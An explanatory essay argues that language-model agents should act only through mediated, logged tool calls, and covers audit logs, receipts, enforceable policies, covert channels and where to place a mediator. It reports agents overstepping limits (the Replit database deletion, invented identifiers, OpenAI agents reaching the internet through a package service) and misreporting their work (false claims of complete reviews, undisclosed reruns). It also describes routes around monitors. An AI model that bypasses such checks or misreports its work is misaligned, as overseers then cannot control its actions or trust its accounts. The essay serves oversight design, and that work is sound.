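# Recorded and Inspectable Tool Calls as a Safety Requirement for Language Model Agents

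## What it means for an agent to act only through recorded tool calls

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it take actions and see their results. Agents now repair code, operate websites and desktop programs, and administer computer systems, often over many steps and with nobody watching each one. The model produces only text, so it cannot delete a file or send a message itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format containing the name of a tool and the arguments for it, and other software carries out the request.

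An agent can affect the world only when ordinary software acts on the text it produces, so that step is an obvious place for a checkpoint. The safety requirement is that every action an agent takes should pass through a component outside the model that records it in a form other people can inspect.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on behalf of a human employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information that should have been withheld. The company then has to find out what happened, whether it broke company rules, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think nobody could answer those questions with confidence in most deployed agent systems.

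### One tool call from start to finish

Before the run in which the office agent sends its email, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs and outputs, and the model chooses when to use one and with what arguments. According to the page, the model "never runs anything on its own".

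When the model "sends" the email, what it actually does is stop writing after a short structured block. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the three fields in the block: an identifier for this particular call, the name of the tool, and the input. For the email it might look like this:

```
id:     call_17
name:   send_email
input:  to:      customer@example.com
        subject: Your account
        body:    (the drafted text)
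```

At this point no mail has been sent. If no program ever read the block, it would have no effect.

The program that does read it belongs to the harness, which Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define as all the code that executes between model calls. The harness parses the block, picking out the tool's name and its arguments. It then hands the call to the mediator, the component that can allow a call, refuse it, or hold it for a person to look at. (The mediator may be a part of the harness or a separate program. What matters is that it sits outside the model and that every call has to go through it.)

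Members of Nian's group built a mediator called Aegis. At this step, it extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans that text for signs of risk, checks it against the operator's rules, and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending. A pending call waits for a human reviewer. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to produce its output. The group was measuring its own tool, but the gap is so wide that a less favorable measurement would probably still show a small delay by comparison.

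If the mediator allows the call, the tool runs. A mail program receives the address and the body and sends the message. This change outside the agent is the side effect, and it is the only step in the cycle that the customer will notice. The tool returns text, such as a confirmation or an error, and the harness places it in the prompt under the original call's identifier. The model reads it on its next turn and either requests another call or finishes.

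The identifier that links each tool result to its call has a security use. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a check on the source of information relied on labels written inside the tools' output. One planted line of text defeated the check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed the vulnerability.

Finally, the audit record is the stored entry for the event. The harness or the mediator writes it, not the model. A single entry at the moment of decision is not quite enough, because a tool can fail after the mediator has allowed it to run. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, counts an allowed call against the agent's quota even when the call's outcome is unknown. An investigator looking into the email would want to know both whether the mediator allowed the call and whether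 the message was sent.

Where a tool runs affects whether a mediator can block a call to it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines and return their results within the same response. If the office agent queried the outside service through a server tool, the query would reach a mediator in the company's own application only after it had run, so the mediator could log it but not refuse it.

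### The requirement in three parts

The requirement has three parts: every action must go through the mediator, each action that does so must leave a record, and someone other than the agent must be able to inspect that record. A system can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

Complete mediation means that no action can take effect without passing through the mediator. Inspecting tool calls does not automatically provide this. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor, points out that monitors at the layer where the harness dispatches tools "see only the actions an agent declares". If the office agent also had a tool for running scripts, a script could send an email by contacting a mail server directly, and the log would contain an entry for the script but none for the email. *Kairos* puts its monitor at a lower layer, where the host machine exchanges data with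 everything else, and relies on an isolation layer to close all other channels.

A system can check an action without recording it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares a messaging application's chat logs with its moderation filter, which can delete a harmful message at once and store nothing. Some cloud providers already sold language models to business customers with live monitoring for abuse and no logging. This protects the customer's secrets, but it would leave the office in the example with nothing to examine the next day, even if the mediator had checked the email carefully before it went out.

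"Every passage" includes the refusals, and Nian and colleagues extend their example to show why. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt to send an email, the agent retried with different wording, and a human approved the second version. A log of successful actions would show only a query and an email. The investigator could not tell whether the agent had reworded the email to get around a rule, and would not know that a colleague had approved it.

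For inspection, the record has to be stored where the agent cannot alter it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent can change files and its own long-term memory, and that a harness removes part of the session's history when it rolls back a failed attempt. A record kept in any of those places could be lost during ordinary work, without any ill intent. They therefore have the harness keep approvals and the audit log in a separate store. The harness can add entries to this store, but the agent cannot modify it. An operator who can rewrite the store could still alter the log, a case Shah and Kathrotia leave out of their threat model.

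### Auditability, auditing and accountability

Nian and colleagues distinguish three similar terms used in the literature. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can say whether the system kept to its rules and, where it broke them, who or what was responsible. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. In the office example, auditing starts when the complaint arrives, but the system's auditability was determined earlier, when somebody decided what the harness would record.

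A little notation shows why the earlier decision matters so much. Nian and colleagues treat a run of an agent as a sequence of steps, each of the form

*s* = (type, in, out, *t*, ctx)

where the entries are the kind of action, its input, its output, the time, and the context, such as who had approved it. The audit record is a different object, *L* = (*R*, σ). Here *R* is a list of entries, each a partial observation of one or more steps, and σ is whatever mechanism protects the list from alteration, which may be nothing at all. The auditor only ever has *L*. Suppose the office has a rule that no email to a customer may go out without prior approval. A check of that rule against *L* can come out three ways: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record cannot settle it. If no entry has a field for approvals, the answer is the third one, however many thousands of entries there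 are. Nian and colleagues go on to divide auditability into five dimensions, one for each thing an auditor's verdict has to contain.

Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to a truism, since they define accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. The claim is false in a looser sense of the word. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A company can accept that kind of responsibility, and pay, without learning what its agent did. But without evidence it cannot tell which part of the system to fix, or show that the fault lay elsewhere.

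Most agent developers already keep records, usually debugging traces, which log prompts, tool names and intermediate steps so that a programmer can see why a run failed. A trace may share much of its content with an audit log, but traces tend to leave out details that an audit needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent trajectories through a monitor able to check rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for any rule that depended on history, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. Nian and colleagues describe similar gaps in monitoring dashboards, which may also lack the caller's identity and any protection against later edits. Someone deciding whether an employee approved the disclosure needs this information, even though a programmer can fix a bug without it.

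The agent's own summary of what it did and why is weaker evidence still. Shavit and colleagues warn that a model asked to justify its actions afterward is likely to confabulate its reasoning, and they report early findings that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out even while they are working. Shah and Kathrotia require harness code to write each record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the office example, if the outside service's reply contained a prompt injection, meaning text that the model wrongly treats as instructions, the model would write its summary with those instructions still in its context. A log can reasonably store the summary as evidence of what the agent reported at the time, but the summary should not replace the entries about what the agent did.

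### Where the idea comes from

The checkpoint is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile and able to run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the solution recommended by a panel of specialists, a reference monitor that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

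Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper proof, since otherwise its checks cannot be trusted. It must always be invoked, and if the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

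Anderson then compared a commercial system of the day with these conditions. The Honeywell 635 had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. Scattering permission checks through a large agent harness creates a similar problem, because an auditor then has to trust all of that code.

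Complete mediation got its name soon afterwards, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper draws out some consequences that apply to agents almost unchanged. The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. It also makes any system that saves time by remembering an earlier permission suspect, since the permission may have changed.

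Neither Anderson's three conditions nor this principle requires a record. Saltzer and Schroeder did discuss recording, which they called "compromise recording", but they were lukewarm about it. In their example, a thief can easily get papers out of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but the damage to the cabinet reveals the theft. They observed that computers rarely suffer that sort of damage, and that a clever attacker can undo any internal record of tampering. Later accounts of the reference monitor added a protected audit trail that covers both failed and successful attempts.

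Proposals specific to language model agents came in 2023 and 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, and are now best read as history. Shavit and colleagues suggested that whoever deploys an agent should give the user a ledger of its actions. They saw this as less burdensome than asking for approval each time, but added that actions the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. They also recommended network controls that limit an agent's dealings with the outside world to monitored channels, because an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to do it.

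A few weeks later, Chan and colleagues described three kinds of measure: identifiers that mark an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They wanted logs from tool providers as well as deployers, because each sees a different part of the agent's activity. In the office example, the outside service would keep a record of the query, which the company could compare with its own. But the logs would cover only "certain inputs and outputs", possibly only the more significant actions. Chan and colleagues also offered the measures as options for study and did not press for immediate adoption.

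Recent designs return to Anderson's stricter terms. In *Agenra*, the agent proposes calls and a reference monitor checks each one before it runs. The agent may use the interface that executes calls, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals. The design assumes that both the monitor and the path from monitor to tool are protected against modification.

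## Why the requirement is made and what it can guarantee

The two main reasons to send every tool call through a recorded checkpoint are safety and correctness. A check outside the model can limit what an agent does even when nobody can predict which calls the model will make. Agents also often misreport their own work, and people can compare those reports with the record of the agents' calls.

### The safety argument

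The safety argument starts from the premise that work on the model alone cannot make its behaviour certain. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, thinks that alignment, steering and careful prompting cannot make an agent safe, though they help a great deal, especially with its success rate and cost. Brooker's reason is that people use agents for their ability to find routes that no programmer planned. The more freedom a model has to solve problems, the harder it is to prove that it will never take a particular route. A model that misreads an instruction or obeys a prompt injection can do as much damage as a hostile one.

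The second premise is that an agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls, since the model itself only writes text. A program that checks every call before it runs can therefore limit those effects without understanding the model. In Brooker's example, an agent handles refunds for a shop, and a layer outside the agent permits one refund per order, never above the purchase price. The shop can then calculate the most it could lose on refunds, whatever text the agent has read.

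What the rule can guarantee depends largely on how the shop writes it. The sample policy in Brooker's post, written for an Amazon product, permits a refund by a particular user if the amount is below 500. It doesn't check earlier refunds or the purchase price, so on its own it would let the agent refund 499 ten times on one cheap order.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the actions a monitor lets through will satisfy a set of rules, whatever sequence of actions an agent proposes. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's behavior, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies it correctly. This can be difficult because a single action, such as fetching a web address, may produce several effects.

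### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any such change. According to SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent later wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, but its own account is poor evidence of the cause.

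The freeze seems to have existed only as text that the model read. SaaStr wrote that nobody could have enforced a true freeze within Replit's architecture. A mediator could have blocked every delete command during the freeze, but a rule protecting only the live data would have been harder to apply. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, so such a rule would have stopped development work too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. These changes limit what the agent can reach or make its mistakes easier to undo, without relying on the model to follow warnings more reliably.

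The agent also told Lemkin that rollback was impossible. In a July 19 post reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but that the rollback then worked. Had he believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost. A mediator that examined only tool calls could not have blocked the false statement, because making it required no tool call. The safety argument therefore applies much less to what agents tell people than to what they do.

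### The correctness argument

False reports like this are common even when nothing has gone wrong and nobody has given the agent a reason to hide anything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read them all at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool call's results. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

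Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled. Claude Opus 5 never simply left the gap out of its report, but it claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 did so in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

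The first of these figures is more reliable than the others, because Smyth and colleagues counted untouched files directly from the recorded calls but used a language model to decide what each report claimed.

Language models can be poor judges of agents' reports of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the final state of their environment. In most parts of a customer-service benchmark, agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of their failures. No model that Advani asked to spot these cases scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because the models relied on the agents' confident closing language. On a coding benchmark, the models scored 0.54 even though they had traces of the agents' calls. Somebody therefore has to compare specific claims with specific entries in the record, rather than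 just give the record to another model and ask whether the task succeeded.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a subtler problem in how two models reported their own experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method for AI models. When they struggled to make progress, both reran near-identical training runs, which makes it more likely that a useless method will look good by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's left them out.

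A list of tool calls would reveal the reruns but not why the models made them. Owen and Bye also had the full transcripts, which show that both models recognized the effect on their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In a later trial, GPT-6 Astra submitted a method derived from a published technique called SDPO without mentioning the source. While working, it had searched the code it was given for the word "SDPO". Such a search is easy to overlook, but a record of it is good evidence of where the idea came from.

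### Receipts for tool results

Several designs automate the comparison between claims and calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes one in which the harness writes a receipt each time a tool returns. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as the senders of emails, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one.

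The model then writes its answer, marks each claim as an observation, an inference or something else, and cites a receipt for it. A checking program looks up the receipts. If a mail search found three emails but the answer mentions five, the program flags the claim.

Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios, two thirds of them with planted errors. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It was best at catching tool calls that had never happened (94.2%) and less good at catching inferences presented as facts (82.3%), where it depends partly on the model to label its own claims correctly. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

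Basu's published formula signs only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It leaves out the number of results, although Basu writes that changing that number would invalidate the signature. Someone able to edit stored receipts could therefore change three results to five and leave the signature valid. A checker would detect the change only by going back to the tool's original output.

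*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing into a separate process and distinguishes a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. Before the user sees a reply, any claim that the agent changed something must match a receipt from the same turn. This check would catch an agent that reports a deletion it never made. It would help less in Lemkin's case, where the agent made a claim about what was possible and a checker could at most flag that no receipt supported it.

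Genuine receipts can also be attached to the wrong claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a statement may come with a valid citation and a valid log, neither of which supports it, perhaps because the statement came from a different run or the source has since changed. To address this, they tie each claim to the exact passage, the version of the source and the sequence of steps that produced it.

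### What follows if the conditions hold

The guarantees behind both arguments are conditional, and it helps to write them out:

- If no action can take effect without passing through the mediator, and the mediator releases only calls that the rules permit, then no forbidden call runs.
- If the mediator also writes a record before it releases each call, and nothing removes or changes that record, then the log lists every call that ran.

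*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate for agent frameworks and states a theorem about it: if every operation with a side effect waits for the gate's release, then every run has the properties the gate enforces. The paper raises the objection that the condition already contains most of the conclusion. It replies that the work is in making the condition true, which is a matter of engineering rather than proof. One measure it offers is a program that scans the code for calls that bypass the gate. The scan does not cover the inside of third-party code, so it makes accidental bypass less likely but does not rule it out.

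Even when the conditions hold, an allowed call may still be harmful. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most existing systems check the safety of single actions, but no current system reliably secures the safety of a whole task at scale. In one set of measurements, models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and looked for other unsafe routes after being blocked. A mediator that only checked whether a call contained an identifier would have let an invented one through.

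The arguments of a call also do not reveal its purpose. The office agent might look up a customer's record to answer a complaint, or to collect addresses because of a prompt injection, and the tool name and arguments could be the same in both cases. A reviewer would have to look at what the agent had read beforehand and what it did next, and might still be unsure.

Information can also leak even when the guarantees hold. Better engineering won't fully prevent this, because there are rules that no monitor of this kind can enforce.

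### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that only watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has to judge each run from the steps so far, without knowing what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a run can break only at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation.

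To put this formally, let *G* be the set of acceptable runs, *x* any run, *x*[..*i*] the first *i* steps of that run, and *y* any continuation. *G* is a safety property if, for every *x*,

*x* ∉ *G* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀*y* : *x*[..*i*]*y* ∉ *G*

Every unacceptable run has a finite opening part that makes it unacceptable, however the run continues.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For the office agent, it might be "send no email after reading a customer record". The monitor only needs to store whether the agent has read a record yet. It allows emails until the agent reads one, then blocks them. A run breaks the rule at the moment the agent sends the forbidden email, and no later step can undo that.

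No finite log can show a violation of the rule "answer every complaint eventually", because the agent might still reply later. Adding a deadline of one day turns the rule into a safety property, because once the agent misses the deadline, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But a monitor that can only stop the agent still couldn't enforce the deadline, since stopping the agent does not produce a reply. Schneider points out more generally that not every safety property has a monitor that can enforce it.

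*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the result to agents, using the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money. One rule caps the total transferred to each recipient per day. Another forbids any sending after the user has withdrawn permission. A mediator can enforce both exactly if it keeps a running total for each recipient and a record of whether permission has been withdrawn. The refund policy needed a similar record of past calls but lacked one. A third rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. This is also a safety property, but enforcing it requires judging whether a text contains personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

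An operator with a fallible judge has to trade missed violations against blocked legitimate calls. Ray shows that any given information allows a best possible trade-off, which no combination of checks using that information can beat. Error rates measured on logs from runs without blocking may also fail to predict what happens once blocking starts, because the agent tries something else when a mediator refuses a call.

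### Information flow and hidden channels

Nobody can tell from a single run whether an agent has obeyed a rule against leaking information, so such a rule isn't a safety property. Suppose the office agent reads that a customer is behind on payments, then writes to a supplier, "We will confirm on Tuesday." If it would have written "Tuesday" whatever the record contained, the email leaks nothing. If it writes "Wednesday" about customers who pay on time, the email reveals the customer's status to anyone who knows the pattern. The log of this run is identical in both cases, because it doesn't show what the agent would have written about another customer.

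Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, the rule "Send no email after reading a customer record" stops records from leaking by email, but it also stops the office agent from doing its job, which is to read records and send emails about them.

The stricter rule covers only email, and there are many other ways to pass on information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in its bill, or open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that a program running alongside can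 detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

The office agent's query to the outside service is rather like Lampson's bill, because the company has to send it and the recipient can read it. An agent could encode information in the wording, order or timing of its queries. A complete log would record all three, but a reviewer could still read it and see only ordinary queries.

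Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because a confined program could then call no other program. Lampson's alternatives were to let the customer decide everything the program puts into a channel, or to accept some leakage and limit how much each channel can carry. For an agent, that might mean fixing the form of its queries and capping their number. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. Leaks are also harder to notice than errors, because wrong answers give the customer evidence and a leak usually leaves no sign. An email to the wrong address would stand out in the log, but a leak through the timing of queries probably wouldn't.

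### Holding actions back

Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only let a program continue or stop it. Later theorists found that edit automata, monitors that can also hold back an action and insert it later, can enforce more rules. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A mediator that must decide at once cannot enforce this rule. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a payment that the agent was about to confirm. An edit automaton can hold the payment and release it when the confirmation arrives. Letting a monitor replace a forbidden call with a harmless one does not expand the set of rules it can enforce.

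*Kairos* applies this idea to agents because a monitor that has to answer yes or no will either refuse legitimate work or release attacks. Such a monitor can only estimate where information came from and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. The *Kairos* monitor can instead delay an effect while the agent continues from a state that the system may later discard. This works for an email, which the agent can treat as sent, but less well for a query to an outside service, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue. Delay also does not solve the problem of information flow, since the monitor still sees only one run.

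### Objections

A common objection is that logs come too late, since recording that a secret was disclosed doesn't make it secret again. Nian and colleagues reply that blocking an action and accounting for it afterwards are separate tasks, and a system needs both. The checkpoint that writes the record can also refuse the call, usually with little delay. This answers the objection for calls that a rule can identify as forbidden, but not for harmful calls that the rules allow and nobody can undo. Lemkin recovered the database because a rollback existed, and even a perfect log would have been little help without one.

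Another objection is that an agent confined to a narrow set of recorded tools is less useful. Brooker answers that the restrictions apply only to what the agent does, so the model can still reason freely. That is true, but the agent is still less useful if it thinks of a good solution and has no permitted way to carry it out. Ray measures this loss as the chance that the mediator blocks or changes a call that complied with the rules. A mediator can always reach zero violations by blocking everything, and Ray warns that this may be the only way to meet a statistical guarantee of safety. How much usefulness an operator gives up depends mostly on the rule. A cap on refunds limits an honest agent very little, whereas a ban on emailing personal information blocks legitimate emails whenever its judge mistakes them for violations.

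The objection that recording creates false confidence is harder to dismiss. Basu raises it about receipts. An answer marked "Fully Verified" agrees with what the tools returned, but a dishonest tool operator could return false data and the answer would get the same mark. In Basu's test, 98.7% of claims with that mark were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. The best reply is probably to have the mark show users only which claims matched which results. Reviewers need to be equally careful with logs. The test by Smyth and colleagues counted a file as "touched" if at least one line of it had reached the model. A manager who took a list of touched files as proof of a thorough review would be making much the same mistake as one who believed the agent's report.

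## Closing the paths that avoid the recorded interface

The office agent's script bypasses the mediator by contacting a mail server directly. Agents can also bypass it through services that the operator meant them to use, which is harder to notice. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI used an internal service for installing software as a message board and then to reach the internet.

### Where to put the mediator

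An operator can put a mediator in the harness, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, at the boundary of the machine or network where the agent runs, or in the service that carries out the action.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool, its arguments, approvals, and what the model had read | What a script does once it is running | The harness's developers, or an agent that takes over the machine it runs on |
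| Gateway | Every call to the tools behind it, from any harness | Traffic that takes another route, and what led up to a call | The gateway's administrators, and whoever sets the network rules |
| Operating system or network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of an action, encrypted contents, and what a permitted service does next | Administrators of the host or firewall, or an agent that gains their rights |
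| Service | The request that arrived and the change it made | Anything done elsewhere, and which agent was calling if several share an account | The service's operator, or anyone with administrator rights there |

Suppose the office agent sends one email with its mail tool and a second from a script. The harness has the most context for the first, which it can tie to the customer record that the model read ten steps earlier and to the colleague who approved the draft. For the second, it may record only that the agent ran a script. Shah and Kathrotia, whose design writes its records in the harness, concede that an attacker could still steer the agent onto a side channel the harness does not log, or flood the harness with events. They also assume that the attacker cannot modify the harness, which is easier to defend if the agent's scripts run on a different machine from the harness.

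A gateway is a separate program that receives requests from many agents, whatever harness each team has written, so a bug in one harness does not remove the check. But it can only check traffic that reaches it, so an agent could bypass it unless the network blocks other routes. In the cloud design that Brooker describes, the agent's environment can send network packets only to the gateway, so the script's email would fail.

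Brooker adds the condition, in a footnote, that nobody should be able to use the tools behind the gateway to cause side effects that their builders did not expect. Brooker thinks much of this work is already done, because cloud services generally assume that their clients may be hostile. The OpenAI incident suggests more caution about software that a company runs for its own staff and agents.

A monitor at the operating system or network level, such as the one in *Kairos*, can catch the second email whichever program sent it, but it doesn't capture what the action meant. A firewall might record that a program opened an encrypted connection to a mail server at 14:02 and sent three kilobytes. This shows that data left the machine, but not who received it or whether anyone had approved sending it.

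The mail service logs the recipient and time of both emails if both went through the company's account. If the script sent the second email through another provider, the company's mail service would have no record of it. The service's log still helps confirm that an email was sent. When another organization runs the service, someone who can alter the company's own logs usually cannot alter the service's log.

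No single place is enough. The network boundary is the best place to block unknown routes, and the harness or gateway is the best place to judge a call, because its arguments and approvals are readable only there. Records from the other places are useful for checking. If one account controls the firewall, the gateway and all the logs, anyone who takes over that account can remove both the checks and the evidence.

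### Who holds the credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. The easiest way to let an agent send mail is to leave the mail account's password in a file that the agent's scripts can read. Any script that can reach the mail server can then send mail as the company, and the server cannot distinguish requests that went through the mediator from those that did not.

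If the mediator holds the mail server's password, the agent's call contains the recipient and the text but no credentials. The mediator checks the call, writes the audit record, adds the password and forwards the request. A script that reaches the mail server directly cannot log in, so a mistake in the firewall rules does not by itself allow unrecorded mail to be sent. A prompt injection also cannot make the model reveal the password, because the model never receives it.

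Each agent, and preferably each run, should also have its own identity at the service. When agents share a credential, the service's log attributes everything they do to the same account. A mediator can fix this by using separate credentials, or by attaching the tool call's identifier to each request it forwards so that an investigator can trace an entry in the service's log to a single call.

This arrangement does not cover services that require no credential, or credentials that the agent finds elsewhere. It also makes the mediator a more attractive target, because anyone who breaks in gets every key it holds. Credentials that expire quickly and permit only a few operations reduce the damage from a break-in.

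### Finding the paths that remain

To find unmediated paths, the operator first lists the agent's outlets, meaning everything through which its activity could affect something outside its own run. These include network connections, shared folders, databases, package services, memory that later runs will read, other agents, and the people who receive the agent's messages. The operator then checks what each outlet can reach. An agent without internet access may still reach the internet through a service that has access, and longer chains work the same way.

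The list of outlets will probably have gaps, and denying access by default makes them less dangerous. The operator blocks everything and then permits named destinations for stated reasons, so an outlet that nobody thought of will probably be blocked. The permissions should cover operations as well as destinations. For example, agents need to download from a package service but seldom need to write to it. Under this policy, agents fail at tasks that need access the operator hasn't permitted, and someone has to handle requests for exceptions.

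A tester then tries to bypass the interface by running harmless actions from the environment where the agent's code runs. A script might send a marked email to a test mailbox, open a connection to a server the company owns, or leave a marked note in a shared folder for a second agent's account to find. The tester records whether each action got through and whether any monitor detected it. If a firewall blocks attempts without reporting them, reviewers will not know that an agent keeps trying.

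The last of the four steps is to compare separate systems' logs of the same period. It is the only step that examines what the agents actually did.

### Matching two logs

In a hypothetical case, a company's firewall records 1,000 outbound connections in one day from the machine where an agent runs. An analyst tries to match each connection to a tool-call record by time, destination and run, and succeeds for 988.

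The 12 unmatched connections are 1.2% of the total, but this does not mean that 1.2% of the agent's actions bypassed the mediator. An analyst has to examine them. Perhaps seven came from the machine checking its clock and fetching updates, three were retries of recorded calls that fell just outside the time window, and two came from a script that contacted a mail server. The analyst would write a narrow exception for the seven and adjust the matching for the three. The last two are evidence of an open path, which is enough to justify closing it and searching older logs for similar connections.

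Each recorded call should also be checked for a matching connection. A call without one may have failed or been answered from a stored copy. But the request may also have left by a route that the firewall does not cover, in which case the firewall's count of 1,000 is incomplete.

The 988 matches are not all harmless either. A match on time and destination shows only that there was a call. An agent that sends confidential data to an approved service in a properly recorded call produces a perfect match. On a busy machine, some matches will also be coincidences, and a wider time window produces more of them. The analyst has much less guessing to do if the mediator stamps each request with the call's identifier and the other log keeps the stamp.

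Comparing the tool-call log with the connection log cannot reveal an action that is missing from both, so the two logs need to come from systems that are unlikely to fail together. If the harness produces both, an action that bypasses the harness will appear in neither.

### What 300 test actions can show

Suppose the tester runs 300 harmless actions outside the interface and the monitors detect every one. That does not show that the monitors never miss. Let *p* be the true miss rate, the chance that a monitor fails to detect an action of this sort. The chance of 300 detections in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

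(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 tests without a miss, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. (For *n* tests without a miss, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.) Smaller rates remain quite possible, since monitors that miss one action in 200 would still pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the actions the tester cares about, which they rarely are. Three hundred copies of one marked email are closer to a single test, because software that catches the first will normally catch the rest. If the tester instead tries six kinds of action 50 times each, the bound for any one kind is about 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% for every kind would take about 300 tests of each.

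The tests give no bound for a seventh kind that nobody tried. This gap matters more with agents than with random faults, because an agent stuck on a task may keep trying different things until one works. A change to the network or the software also makes the old result doubtful, so the tests need repeating.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In mid-2026 OpenAI was training and testing models in sealed-off computer environments, many without direct internet access. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. The agents got those packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally.

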